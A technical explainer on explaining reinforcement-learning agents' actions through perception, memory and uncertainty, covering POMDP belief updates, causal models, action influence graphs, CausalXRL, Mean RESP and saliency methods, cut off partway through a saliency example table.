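# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's actions by what it perceives, remembers and is uncertain about

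## How a reinforcement-learning agent comes to an action

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of why a trained agent acts as it does. The explanation usually has several parts, because an action can depend on what the agent currently observes, what it remembers from earlier observations, and how uncertain it remains given both.

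### The loop and its vocabulary

A reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image or sensor readings, and responds with an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives the next observation and a reward, a number that the designer has arranged to be high when things go well. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's part of this loop as two functions. The first computes a new internal state from the old internal state, the last action and the new observation. The second, called the policy, turns the internal state into an action. A policy usually gives a probability for each available action, and most current systems compute it with a neural network.

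Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the total reward from a given moment on. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there, and the Q-value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows its policy.

The standard model of all this is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). With these the Q-value has a compact form:

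Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over all next states s′

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In a Markov decision process the agent also observes the state itself, so it needs no memory, and everything that distinguishes one decision from another is in the current observation.

### When the observation leaves the state open

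In most real tasks, the agent's current observation doesn't tell it everything it needs to choose a good action. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building where many corridor crossings look the same and the sensors sometimes mistake one kind of crossing for another. A robot that maps each observation straight to an action must do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Adding some randomness helps a little, because the robot then sometimes picks the right action for the place it is in. To act well, it has to use its history of observations and actions.

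The formal model for this case is the partially observable Markov decision process. It adds to the ordinary one a set of observations and a function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent can then summarise its history as a belief, a probability distribution over the states of the world, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b:

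b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ P(o | a, b), summed over all previous states s

The sum spreads the old belief over the places the action may have led to. The factor O weights each place by how well it fits the new observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues show how an agent updates its belief about where it is in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts out assigning a probability of one third to each ordinary square. After it moves east and does not find the goal, the probabilities are 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another move east without finding the goal,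 they are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent should now be fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though every square it has observed looked the same.

An agent that computes its belief correctly needs no other memory, because no further detail of the history would help it predict the state or get more reward. The most probable state alone is not enough. An agent that is unsure where it is may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess, and only the full distribution over states shows how unsure it is.

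Computing exact beliefs is intractable for any problem of reasonable size, according to *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and the formula also requires a model of the world, which the agent seldom has. Many methods therefore let a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from step to step, learn its own compact version of the history, as *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes. That vector only has to be useful for earning reward, so it need not be a belief.

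### A corridor with a lamp and a sign

A simple corridor task illustrates these quantities. A reward of 1 lies to the left or right of the corridor's end, with equal probability. At the first of five steps, the agent sees a lamp that shows "left" or "right" and is correct with probability 0.8. The agent then walks down the corridor in the dark, where its observations are the same whatever the lamp showed. At the fifth step it sees a junction. It can turn immediately or first read a sign that shows the correct side, which reduces its total reward by c. A wrong turn gives no reward, and rewards are not discounted.

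If the lamp shows left, Bayes' rule gives a belief in "left" of (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. The darkness is equally likely whether the correct turn is left or right, so the belief is still 0.8 at the junction. Turning left at once then has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. Reading the sign first guarantees the correct turn and has a value of 1 − c. The best agent therefore reads the sign when c is below 0.2 and turns left without reading it when c is above 0.2.

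An agent that has forgotten the lamp's signal has a belief of 0.5, so a blind turn is worth 0.5 and it should give up as much as 0.5 in reward to read the sign. If the penalty for reading is 0.3, the forgetful agent reads the sign and the one that remembers does not, although both face the same junction. An onlooker who sees an agent accept that penalty cannot tell whether it lost the lamp's signal or kept the signal but trusted it too little, acting as if the lamp were right less than 70% of the time.

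The corridor derives from a maze in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory*, where Bakker tested whether agents could learn to use information from many steps earlier. A sign at the start always correctly showed which way to turn at a junction N steps later. A correct turn earned a reward of 4 and a wrong one −0.1. Bakker used a recurrent network with long short-term memory (LSTM), in which adjustable gates control what the memory cells store, release and erase. All ten training runs succeeded at every corridor length tested up to 50, and success declined gradually in longer corridors. A simpler recurrent network and a table-based agent with one switchable bit of memory both began to fail at shorter lengths, although the task requires only one bit.

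The paid sign is modelled on the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two doors, one with a reward of 10 behind it and the other with a tiger that brings a penalty of 100. It can open a door or listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. If the agent opens a door with no information, its expected reward is (10 − 100) ÷ 2 = −45. After one growl from the left, the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is still negative, at 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. For an agent that starts with no information and plays indefinitely, the best policy is to keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five.

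An agent can follow this policy by keeping only the difference between the number of growls from the left and from the right. It acts exactly as well as an agent that computes probabilities at every step, but its memory contains no probability such as 0.97. In the corridor, the lamp's reliability is always 0.8, so training can build that value into the network's fixed weights as a tendency to read signs when the penalty for reading is small and pass them when it is large. The agent then has to remember only which side the lamp showed, which takes one bit. It would have to remember how sure it was only if the lamp's reliability varied from one walk to the next.

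### From observation to action inside a network

In a typical recurrent agent, an encoder first turns the observation into a shorter list of numbers, eₜ. For images the encoder is usually a stack of convolutional layers, which respond to local patterns. A recurrent layer then combines eₜ with what it carried over from the step before:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, eₜ, aₜ₋₁)

The vector hₜ is the recurrent state. An output layer uses it to compute a score for each action, and another function turns the scores into probabilities. In many designs, a second output layer estimates the value from the same vector.

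Perception enters through eₜ and memory through hₜ₋₁. At the corridor's junction, e₅ is the same whichever way the lamp pointed, so if the agent turns the way the lamp showed, the information about the lamp's direction must have come through h₄.

Uncertainty has no separate input of its own. Uncertainty about the state of the world may be present in hₜ, mixed with everything else there, or it may have shaped the weights during training. Other kinds, such as uncertainty from too little training, need not appear in hₜ at all. The action probabilities don't reveal uncertainty either. For example, when reading the sign carries a high penalty, the best corridor agent turns left with probability 1 even though its belief that left is correct is only 0.8.

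Other agents use a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, which can take in a whole window of past steps at each decision. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, call the length of this window the context length and compare it with the delay between an event and the decision that depends on it. By their count, the delay between the lamp and the turn is 5, so a transformer with a context of five steps still has the lamp among its inputs at the junction. A recurrent network has a context length of 1, so the lamp can affect the decision only through the recurrent state.

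### Gradients, masks and probes

Much of the explanatory work on such networks uses one of three tools.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. If p is the probability of turning left and x the brightness of one pixel, then ∂p/∂x is the change in p per unit of x, for changes small enough that the network behaves almost linearly. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes these derivatives for all inputs in a single backward pass, which takes little compute. It can also compute derivatives with respect to inputs from earlier time steps. The sensitivity of the turn to the lamp is a product with one factor for each step between them, and when the factors are small the product shrinks towards zero. Bakker identifies this shrinkage as the weakness of the simpler recurrent network. A gradient can also be near zero because the network already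 gives "left" a probability of almost 1. Dimming the lamp slightly then barely changes that probability, even though the lamp determined the choice.

Masking is a cruder method, in which the researcher replaces part of the input with a filler, runs the network again and compares the two outputs. Because the change is large, masking can register an influence that the gradient misses, but it needs a separate run for each part. The filler is hard to choose, because an agent that has never seen an unlit lamp may respond to one in a way that has little to do with how it normally uses the lamp. A filler drawn from the agent's ordinary experience avoids this problem. For example, if an agent always follows the lamp, replacing a "left" signal with a random one lowers its probability of turning left from 1 to 0.5. This drop measures how much the action depended on the signal.

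A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a specific quantity from a network's internal activity. In the corridor example, the researcher would record h₄ over a thousand walks, label each record with the side the lamp had shown, train a simple classifier on most of the records and test it on the rest. Near-perfect accuracy would mean that the lamp's side could still be read from h₄ after three steps in the dark. Before the sign, a probe for the prize's side could not do better than about 80%, because the agent has received nothing more reliable than the lamp. A probe may also read a quantity that plays no part in the agent's choice, so showing that the quantity causes the action requires a separate test.

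### How the field came to these questions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz, 2021) traces the wish to have programs explain their conclusions to the expert systems of the mid-1970s, which could print the chain of rules behind an answer. A neural network has no such chain. When AlphaGo played a surprising 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its developer David Silver reportedly had no insight into the choice until he had gone through the program's calculations.

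Research on explaining agents has since grown large. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers up to 2024 and finds no agreed way of classifying them. It sorts them first by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and then by how they explain it. A large group of 88 papers present ways to build policies that people can read, such as decision trees, which either replace the network or imitate it. An explanation that traces one turn at a junction to the lamp belongs with the explanations of single actions.

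Dazeley and colleagues organise the field around causes. They use "Broad-XAI" to mean explanations that combine several sources into one coherent account, fitted to the person who asks. Their framework adapts a psychological model of how people explain behaviour. It has seven elements: an outcome, the action or outside event that causes it, and four influences on the action, which are the agent's goal, its disposition (a temporary internal motive), others' expectations of it, and its perception. They found that most existing work fits a much smaller version, in which perception leads to action and action to outcome. They list five questions about perception: what the agent perceived, how this contributed to the action, why it did not lead to a different action, what change in perception would have led to a different action, and how perception affected the outcome.

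Memory is not a separate element among the framework's seven. "Perception" covers the raw observation, the features that a network extracts from it and the belief state. Dazeley and colleagues therefore treat explaining perception as much the same problem as explaining an image classifier, because the network is doing the same job at any single moment. This is reasonable for an agent that observes the full state. It fails at the corridor's junction, where two agents that see identical images turn in opposite directions, so the image alone cannot explain the difference.

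## What it means for an action to be caused by something in the agent

When two agents see the same junction and turn in opposite directions, the difference must come from inside them, for instance from what each remembers of the lamp. But "the agent turned left because of its memory" can mean three things, and one can be true of a turn when another is false.

### Sensitivity, share and cause

The weakest claim is that some output of the agent changes when the memory does. That output may be a score, which can change without changing the action. Suppose reading the sign carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent remembers "left". It scores a left turn at 0.8, a right turn at 0.2 and reading the sign at 0.9, so it reads the sign. If its memory changes to "right", the scores of the two turns swap, but it still reads the sign.

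A share is one contributor's portion of the credit for a result. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties together have a majority. The Shapley value averages what each party adds to a coalition across all the orders in which the parties could join, and it gives each party a third of the credit. Yet when all three support a motion, any one of them could switch sides and the motion would still pass. A party can therefore have a share in a result that would have happened without its support.

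Saying that an agent's memory caused its action means that the agent would have acted differently if its memory had been different. An engineer needs to know whether this is true before altering the memory to change the behaviour. To test it, the engineer has to know what else changes when the memory does.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model specifies which quantities respond to which. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe its four parts: exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, which the model accounts for; an equation for each endogenous variable that gives its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. In their example, eating fruit raises a sailor's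 intake of vitamin C, which prevents scurvy. The equation for scurvy contains vitamin C but not fruit, because fruit helps only through the vitamin.

For a corridor agent that computes its belief explicitly, the exogenous variables are the side of the prize, G, and whether the lamp errs. The remaining variables are the lamp's signal L, the memory M, the reliability q that the agent assumes for the lamp, the belief b in "left", and the action A at the junction:

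- L = G, or the opposite side if the lamp errs
- M = L
- q = 0.8
- b = q if M is "left", 1 − q if M is "right", 0.5 if M is empty
- A = a turn to the more probable side if max(b, 1 − b) > 1 − c, otherwise reading the sign

An intervention replaces one equation with a constant and leaves the others in place. Setting M to "right", written do(M = right), changes the belief and possibly the action, but not the lamp or the prize. This differs from selecting the walks in which M was already "right", because in those walks the lamp had shown right, so the prize was on the right 80% of the time. When a researcher writes "right" into the memory on walks chosen at random, the prize is on the right only half the time.

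A counterfactual concerns one particular episode. Suppose the lamp showed left and the agent turned left but found nothing. Across all walks in which the lamp shows left, a right turn wins 20% of the time. On this walk, a right turn would have won, because the prize must have been on the right. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) makes the same point about Markov decision processes. Their transition probabilities predict what an action will lead to on average, but they don't determine what would have happened in a given episode after a different action. A structural causal model can determine this because it keeps the episode's exogenous values fixed.

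Deng and colleagues note that people usually can't collect counterfactual data, because nobody can go through the same situation twice. But a researcher can collect it for an agent's choice of action by running the same network again from the same recurrent state, with the same random numbers and one quantity changed, and observing which action it chooses.

### Interventions on the corridor agent

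Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things an explanation can be about: behaviour, outcomes and predictions. Behaviour is the action the agent takes. An outcome is a consequence of acting, such as the return the agent obtains, and a prediction is an estimate of an outcome, such as the agent's estimate of that return. They found that earlier work applying Shapley values to reinforcement learning often did not make clear which of the three it explained.

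The corridor shows how much the three can differ. In the table, the lamp has shown left, and its actual accuracy is 80%. The returns include the penalty for reading the sign.

| Penalty c | Change to the agent | Behaviour | Return expected | Average return obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | turns left | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | memory set to "right" | turns right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | memory erased | reads the sign | 0.7 | 0.7 |
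| 0.1 | none | reads the sign | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | memory set to "right" | reads the sign | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | assumed reliability set to 0.95 | turns left | 0.95 | 0.8 |

With a penalty of 0.3, flipping the memory reverses the turn, so the remembered side is a cause of the behaviour. It is also a cause of the outcome, because after the flip the agent usually turns the wrong way. It is not a cause of the agent's prediction, since the agent expects 0.8 whichever side it remembers.

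With a penalty of 0.1, the agent reads the sign whether it remembers "left" or "right". Raising the reliability it assumes for the lamp to 0.95 makes it turn at once instead, because turning at once then has an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.9 for reading. So the agent reads the sign because of how certain it is, not because of which direction it remembers. This change also raises the return the agent expects but lowers the return it gets, because the lamp itself has not improved. If the lamp really were correct 95% of the time, both returns would be 0.95.

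Erasing the memory has a different effect from flipping it. Erasure removes the remembered side and also lowers the agent's certainty from 0.8 to 0.5, so with a penalty of 0.3 the agent reads the sign. A researcher who tried only erasure would learn that the memory matters, but not whether the side or the certainty made the difference. Flipping changes the side and keeps the certainty at 0.8.

The test with 0.95 requires an agent that stores the assumed reliability as a separate number. If training has built the lamp's reliability into a network's weights, the researcher has no such number to change at the junction. Replacing the lamp with a more reliable one would not help either, because the network would still respond to it as it did to the old one.

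### Contrasts, joint causes and back-up causes

The cause of an action also depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) begins every explanation by identifying a fact, the action the agent took, and a foil, the action it could have taken instead. With a penalty of 0.3, the agent goes left rather than right because it remembers "left". That memory doesn't explain why it goes left rather than reading the sign, because an agent that remembers "right" doesn't read the sign either. The agent does read the sign if the assumed reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.65, so the cause relative to that foil is the agent's certainty.

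The agent would not have turned left without both the memory of "left" and enough trust in the lamp. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a user gets coffee only if two conditions hold, and treats the two together as the cause. Nashed and colleagues use a stricter definition, from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which an actual cause must contain nothing superfluous. Each condition would then be a cause on its own, because removing either one is enough to stop the user from getting coffee.

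Overdetermination, in which several sufficient causes are present at once, is harder to handle. Suppose a network stores the lamp's side in two groups of neurons and turns left if at least one group holds "left". Changing either group alone leaves the turn as it was, so a test that changes one thing at a time would find that neither group caused it. Halpern and Pearl's definition deals with this by allowing a second change. A variable X is a cause of an action if there is a set of other variables, called the witness set, that can take values for which two conditions hold:

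- with the witness set at those values, some change to X changes the action
- with the witness set at those values, or only part of it, the action stays the same as long as X keeps its actual value

In the example, the researcher sets the second group to "right". The agent still turns left while the first group holds "left", but turns right when the first group changes too. The first group is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. The second condition prevents the researcher from changing the action through the witness set alone and then attributing the change to X.

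Nashed and colleagues grade causes by responsibility, 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of variables in the witness set. A variable that can change the action on its own has a responsibility of 1, and each group of neurons has a responsibility of 1/2. Each party in the parliament also has 1/2 for a motion that all three support, because one other party must switch before its vote becomes decisive. The three parties' responsibilities add up to 1.5, while Shapley shares always add up to the whole effect, so the two measures are not interchangeable even when they rank the contributors the same way.

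Allowing a witness set does not turn everything into a cause. With a penalty of 0.1, the content of the memory is still not a cause of reading the sign, because any assumed reliability that makes the agent read the sign when it remembers "left" also makes it read the sign when it remembers "right" or nothing.

### Action influence models

The corridor's equations are known because they were written down in advance. For a trained agent, somebody has to supply or learn them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) do both. Their main example is an agent that plays a reduced version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army. The agent has four actions, and nine variables describe its situation, including the numbers of supply depots, barracks and destroyed enemy units.

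An action influence model is a structural causal model in which every arrow belongs to an action. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it, so the number of supply depots has one that applies when the agent builds a depot. The method works as follows:

1. A person draws the graph, deciding which variables can affect which and under what action.
2. While the agent trains, the program stores each state, action, reward and next state. It fits the equations to these records by regression, and each record updates only the equations of the action taken.
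3. To answer "Why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward variables at the end of the graph. It reports the first and last links of this chain and leaves out the middle.
4. To answer "Why not that action?", it uses the equations to simulate the conditions that would favour the alternative, and reports how they differ from the actual ones.

In one case the agent builds a supply depot and a person asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one supply depot, whereas it has three in the simulated conditions for building barracks. The explanation is that the agent built the depot to have more supply depots, with the eventual goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings.

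Madumal and colleagues tested whether the models could predict an agent's next action in six environments. The test program uses each equation to compute a variable's next value, then predicts the action whose equation gives the largest change from the current value. With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, 83.8% in a pole-balancing task and 68.4% in a spacecraft-landing task. Accuracy was 56.9% in a walking task with continuous actions, which the method can't represent properly.

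They also ran a study with 120 people in four equal groups. All participants watched clips of the agent playing. Three groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions, and the fourth received no explanations. Participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one. The group with causal explanations averaged 10.90 out of 16, compared with 10.20 for a group with a more detailed version of the causal graph, 8.97 for a group told only which variables an action was likely to increase, and 8.53 for the group without explanations.

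Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and the groups without causal explanations scored barely higher than that. The standard causal explanations did significantly better than both alternatives, including when "I don't know" earned no points. The more detailed graph did not do significantly better than either alternative. Participants' trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

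### CausalXRL

The main weakness Madumal and colleagues acknowledge is that their graph is drawn by hand. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, learn the graph from recorded games instead, and they drop the action labels. They argue that in a game with many units, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base is always present when those units attack, which anyone watching can already see. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which both sides gather resources, build barracks and produce several kinds of fighters.

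Experts first choose the variables, which in MicroRTS are counts of each type of unit on each side. The program then replays games by the trained agent and records how the counts change. For every ordered pair of variables, j and i, it fits a model f that predicts the next change in i from j and all the other variables. The model is a sum of many small decision trees, known as Bayesian additive regression trees, which also gives a range of uncertainty for its estimates. The estimated effect of j on i in a situation x is

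effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x)

where 1 and 0 are two values of j and x holds the other variables fixed. For a count, these default values are one standard deviation above its average and the average itself. The program draws an arrow from j to i if the effect has the same sign across nearly all its estimates. More exactly, either the 2.5th percentile must be above zero or the 97.5th below it. The result is a global graph for the agent's games as a whole. Running the same fitted models on a single game state gives a local graph, with a strength on each arrow.

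With n variables, the search fits about n² models, or 182 for 14 variables. Older methods test whether pairs of variables are statistically independent given sets of others. The computation they need grows, in the worst case, as n^(k+2), where k is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. On a version of MicroRTS with 14 variables, CausalXRL took 0.5 seconds, and two older methods took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds.

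The speed relies on a strong assumption, called ignorability, that the chosen variables include everything that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Leaving out an agent's memory can easily violate this assumption. For example, a corridor agent might drift to the left wall after the lamp shows left, and later turn left. If the variables include its position but not its memory, the program will find a strong effect of position on the turn. But pushing the agent to the other wall would not change the turn, because its memory caused both the drift and the turn. Zhang and colleagues reduce one such risk by adding the time step as a variable, since many things in a strategy game happen at similar stages. In MicroRTS, both players also see the full state of the game, which makes the assumption more plausible than in a partially observable task.

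Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity analysis shows that some arrows depend on the threshold. When they widened the required interval from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared. One of them ran from the enemy's barracks to its heavy fighters, although barracks produce heavy fighters under the rules of the game. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that an effect is absent. At 99%, the graph also lost the two arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged fighters, which they had interpreted as a trade-off in what the agent produces.

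They tested faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the action, by using the local graphs to predict the agent's actions. In the MicroRTS version, the graphs were right 86.0% of the time, against 80.3% for an ordinary decision tree. In the pole-balancing task, the tree did better, at 94.1% against 91.4%. The test included only states in which the graph had found causes for the action. It also can't separate causes from correlates, because a correlate, such as the agent's position in the corridor, can predict an action just as well.

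Eight experienced players of strategy games then tried the system. When they had a local graph, they answered all eight prediction questions correctly. When they could instead look back through earlier states and see scores for individual features, they got four of eight right. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave these average ratings:

| Statement | Global graph | Local graph |
|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand what the agents were doing | 4.50 | 4.63 |
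| Was satisfying | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| Contained enough information | 3.75 | 4.38 |
| I am confident the agents will act as explained | not asked | 4.38 |
| I can anticipate the agents' next moves | not asked | 4.00 |
| Was consistent with the agents' strategies | not asked | 4.75 |

Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory, and eight people and eight answers per condition are hardly enough to support a stronger claim. The study also has no ratings of a rival method for comparison. One of the questions was which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy fighters, and a person could answer that by understanding the game, without knowing how the agent chooses.

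### The objection that the graph describes the game

An action influence model describes what actions do in the environment, but arguably leaves out what in the agent produced them. The program that predicts the next action uses only the fitted equations and the current state, and never runs the agent's network. Two agents that play the same game differently would have much the same graph, so the graph can't explain why they differ.

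In the corridor, such a graph would show that a left turn brings the reward if the prize is on the left, and that reading the sign guarantees a correct turn at a penalty of c. Both facts hold whether the agent has forgotten the lamp or remembers it but trusts it too little. The explanation "It read the sign to be sure of the prize" also fits both cases. Anyone repairing the agent has to know which case applies, because the first calls for a better memory and the second for a better estimate of the lamp's reliability.

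The objection applies less to CausalXRL, because the counts in its records depend partly on what the agent chose to build. But they also depend on the rules and the opponent. An arrow from the agent's barracks to its light fighters could reflect the agent's strategy, the rule that barracks produce fighters, or both, and the graph doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Madumal and colleagues can reply that they set out to explain behaviour through knowledge of how actions influence the environment. They cite psychological research in which people treat the goal as the most important part of explaining an action. This reply has some merit, because training strengthens actions that lead to reward, so a well-trained agent's actions usually serve the reward at the end of the causal chain. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their graphs are surrogates for the policy's behaviour in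 the recorded games, not that they recover the agent's internal computations.

The limited claim is fair, but it leaves the causes inside the agent unknown. Explaining actions by goals works worst for badly trained agents, which are the ones people most need to understand. An agent that always turns left, whatever the lamp showed, would get the same explanation as one that turns left because it remembers what the lamp showed, since a left turn leads to the same places for both.

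### Looking for causes in the decision process

For agents that plan with an explicit model, researchers can avoid the objection by building the causal graph from the calculation that produces the action. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues do this for Markov decision processes in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022), and they extended the framework in their 2025 paper. The framework uses two graphs, for different kinds of question.

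One graph has three layers. Separate facts about the situation, called state factors, determine the state, and the state determines the action. Because the policy stays fixed, this graph can be used to find which state factors made the agent act as it did. The other graph contains the equations a planner uses to compute its policy. Rewards and transition probabilities determine the values of later states, these determine the values of earlier ones, and the planner chooses the action with the highest value. This graph can be used to find whether a different reward would have led to a different action.

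The analyst decides which variables may count as causes and puts the rest in a fixed context. Nashed and colleagues compare this with a house fire, which needs oxygen, although nobody would name oxygen as its cause. The discount factor goes into the context for the same reason.

Their algorithm, Mean RESP, then searches for causes among the state factors. It first tries every alternative value of a factor with an empty witness set, and scores the factor by the number of alternatives that change the action, divided by the number of values the factor can take. If no alternative changes the action, it tries witness sets of one variable, then two, and so on. It then averages the score over the ways of setting the witness variables and divides by one plus the number of those variables. In the corridor with a penalty of 0.3, the memory can hold "left", "right" or nothing, and both alternatives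 to "left" change the action. If the memory counts as a state factor, its score is 2/3.

In the 2022 paper, Nashed and colleagues apply the method to a simulated robot that moves on a grid towards one of four goals and breaks down if it goes too long without repair. In one situation, the robot turns left with two steps remaining before it fails. The algorithm gives a score of 0.85 to the remaining time, 0.68 to the robot's position and 0.60 to the type of square it is on. The remaining time matters most because the robot would break down on the way if it headed straight for the nearest rewarding goal.

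In another situation, the algorithm identifies which goals' rewards made the robot turn left. When repairs carry a small penalty, the rewards at two goals are causes. When repairs instead earn a small reward, only one of the two remains a cause, because the robot now plans to stop at a repair square and collect that reward repeatedly. The missing cause points to a mistake in how the designer set the rewards, which an explanation based only on the robot's position and surroundings would not have revealed.

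Exact searches require a lot of computation. The worst-case time of Mean RESP grows as 2^(2F) for F state factors, so each added factor multiplies it by four, before counting the values each factor can take. For larger problems, the framework samples the alternatives or limits the size of the witness set, but this misses some causes. In a study of explanations for a simulated car's manoeuvres, 189 participants ranked each kind of causal explanation above an older method that used the same kind of information. Their preference doesn't show that the explanations are correct, which depends on the graph matching the planner's calculation.

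This guarantee does not hold for a trained network, because its rewards and transition probabilities are not explicit quantities that a researcher can change. A planner that recalculates its policy responds to a new reward at once. A network's policy is shaped by the reward only during training, so changing the reward at the junction has no effect until the agent trains again. Mean RESP still applies to a network's inputs, since a researcher can vary those and see how the action changes.

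Neither graph includes memory, because both assume that the agent observes the full state. For a recurrent agent, the researcher has to add the recurrent state as a variable and find a change to its numbers that amounts to "the lamp showed right". One way is to record h₄ on a walk where the lamp showed right and write that vector into the network on a walk where it showed left. The network then continues from a state it has been in before. If the agent turns right, something in that vector caused the turn, though the swap alone doesn't establish which numbers were responsible.

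## Perception: maps of what an agent responds to in an image

Perception here means how an agent's action depends on its current observation. A researcher tests it by changing the current image but not the recurrent state.

A sensor usually picks up much more than the agent's action depends on. At the first step of the corridor, the lamp is clearly visible in the camera image, but the agent walks forward whichever side the lamp indicates. A map of the agent's perception would therefore not highlight the lamp at that step. It could not highlight the lamp at the junction either, because the lamp is no longer in the image.

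Guo and colleagues found in 2021 that maps of game-playing agents grew more like human gaze during training, and that this was associated with better play, as Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) recount in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This similarity suggests that agents and people rely on similar things, but a map could match human gaze perfectly and still misdescribe the network.

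### Three ways to make a map

A saliency map scores each region of an image by how much it contributed to an output, and displays the scores as bright and dark areas. The oldest method uses the gradient:

S(i) = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Here x is the image, xᵢ is one pixel, and f is an output such as the score of the chosen action. The resulting pictures are often hard to interpret. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) attributes this to the fact that the gradient describes tiny changes in any direction, including ones that correspond to nothing that could happen in the game.

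They blur the image instead. Their agents played Atari games, simple video games that serve as a standard test in the field. For each point, the program mixes the current frame I with a blurred copy A:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, and the mask M is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it. If the ball in Pong is there, the blur makes its position less certain. The program then runs the network on I′ and computes

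S = ½ Σ (zₐ − z′ₐ)², summed over all actions a

where zₐ and z′ₐ are the network's scores for action a before and after the blur. These scores, called logits, go into the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum. Greydanus and colleagues blur only the current frame, so whatever the recurrent state holds from earlier frames stays intact. They place a blur at every fifth pixel in each direction, which comes to 256 runs for a frame of 80 by 80 pixels. They make a second map for the value estimate in the same way.

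Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that this score responds to changes in any action. In one of their chess positions, the program Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the older methods mark it as important. Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), has four steps:

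1. Apply softmax to the Q-values and find the drop in the chosen action's probability when the feature is removed: Δp = P(before) − P(after).
2. Apply softmax to the remaining actions only, and measure how far their distribution has moved with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two distributions are identical.
3. Convert D into a similarity between 0 and 1: K = 1/(1 + D).
4. Combine the two as a harmonic mean: S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

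The score is high only if the removal hurts the chosen action and leaves the others much as they were relative to each other.

### A patch that shifts every Q-value

Suppose a panel at the corridor's junction shows a bonus of 1 that the agent will receive at the end of the walk, whatever it does. A notice on the wall shows the penalty of 0.3 for reading the sign. The agent remembers "left", so its Q-values are 1.8 for turning left, 1.2 for turning right and 1.7 for reading the sign. It turns left because that action has the highest Q-value.

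Blurring the panel removes the expected bonus from all three. Suppose also that blurring the left doorway lowers the Q-value of the left turn alone by 1, and that without a legible notice the agent assumes a penalty of 0.1. Using Q-values in place of logits for the blur score gives these results:

| Patch blurred | Left | Right | Read sign | Action | Blur score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
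| none | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | turns left | – | – |
| bonus panel | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 | turns left | 1.5 | 0 |
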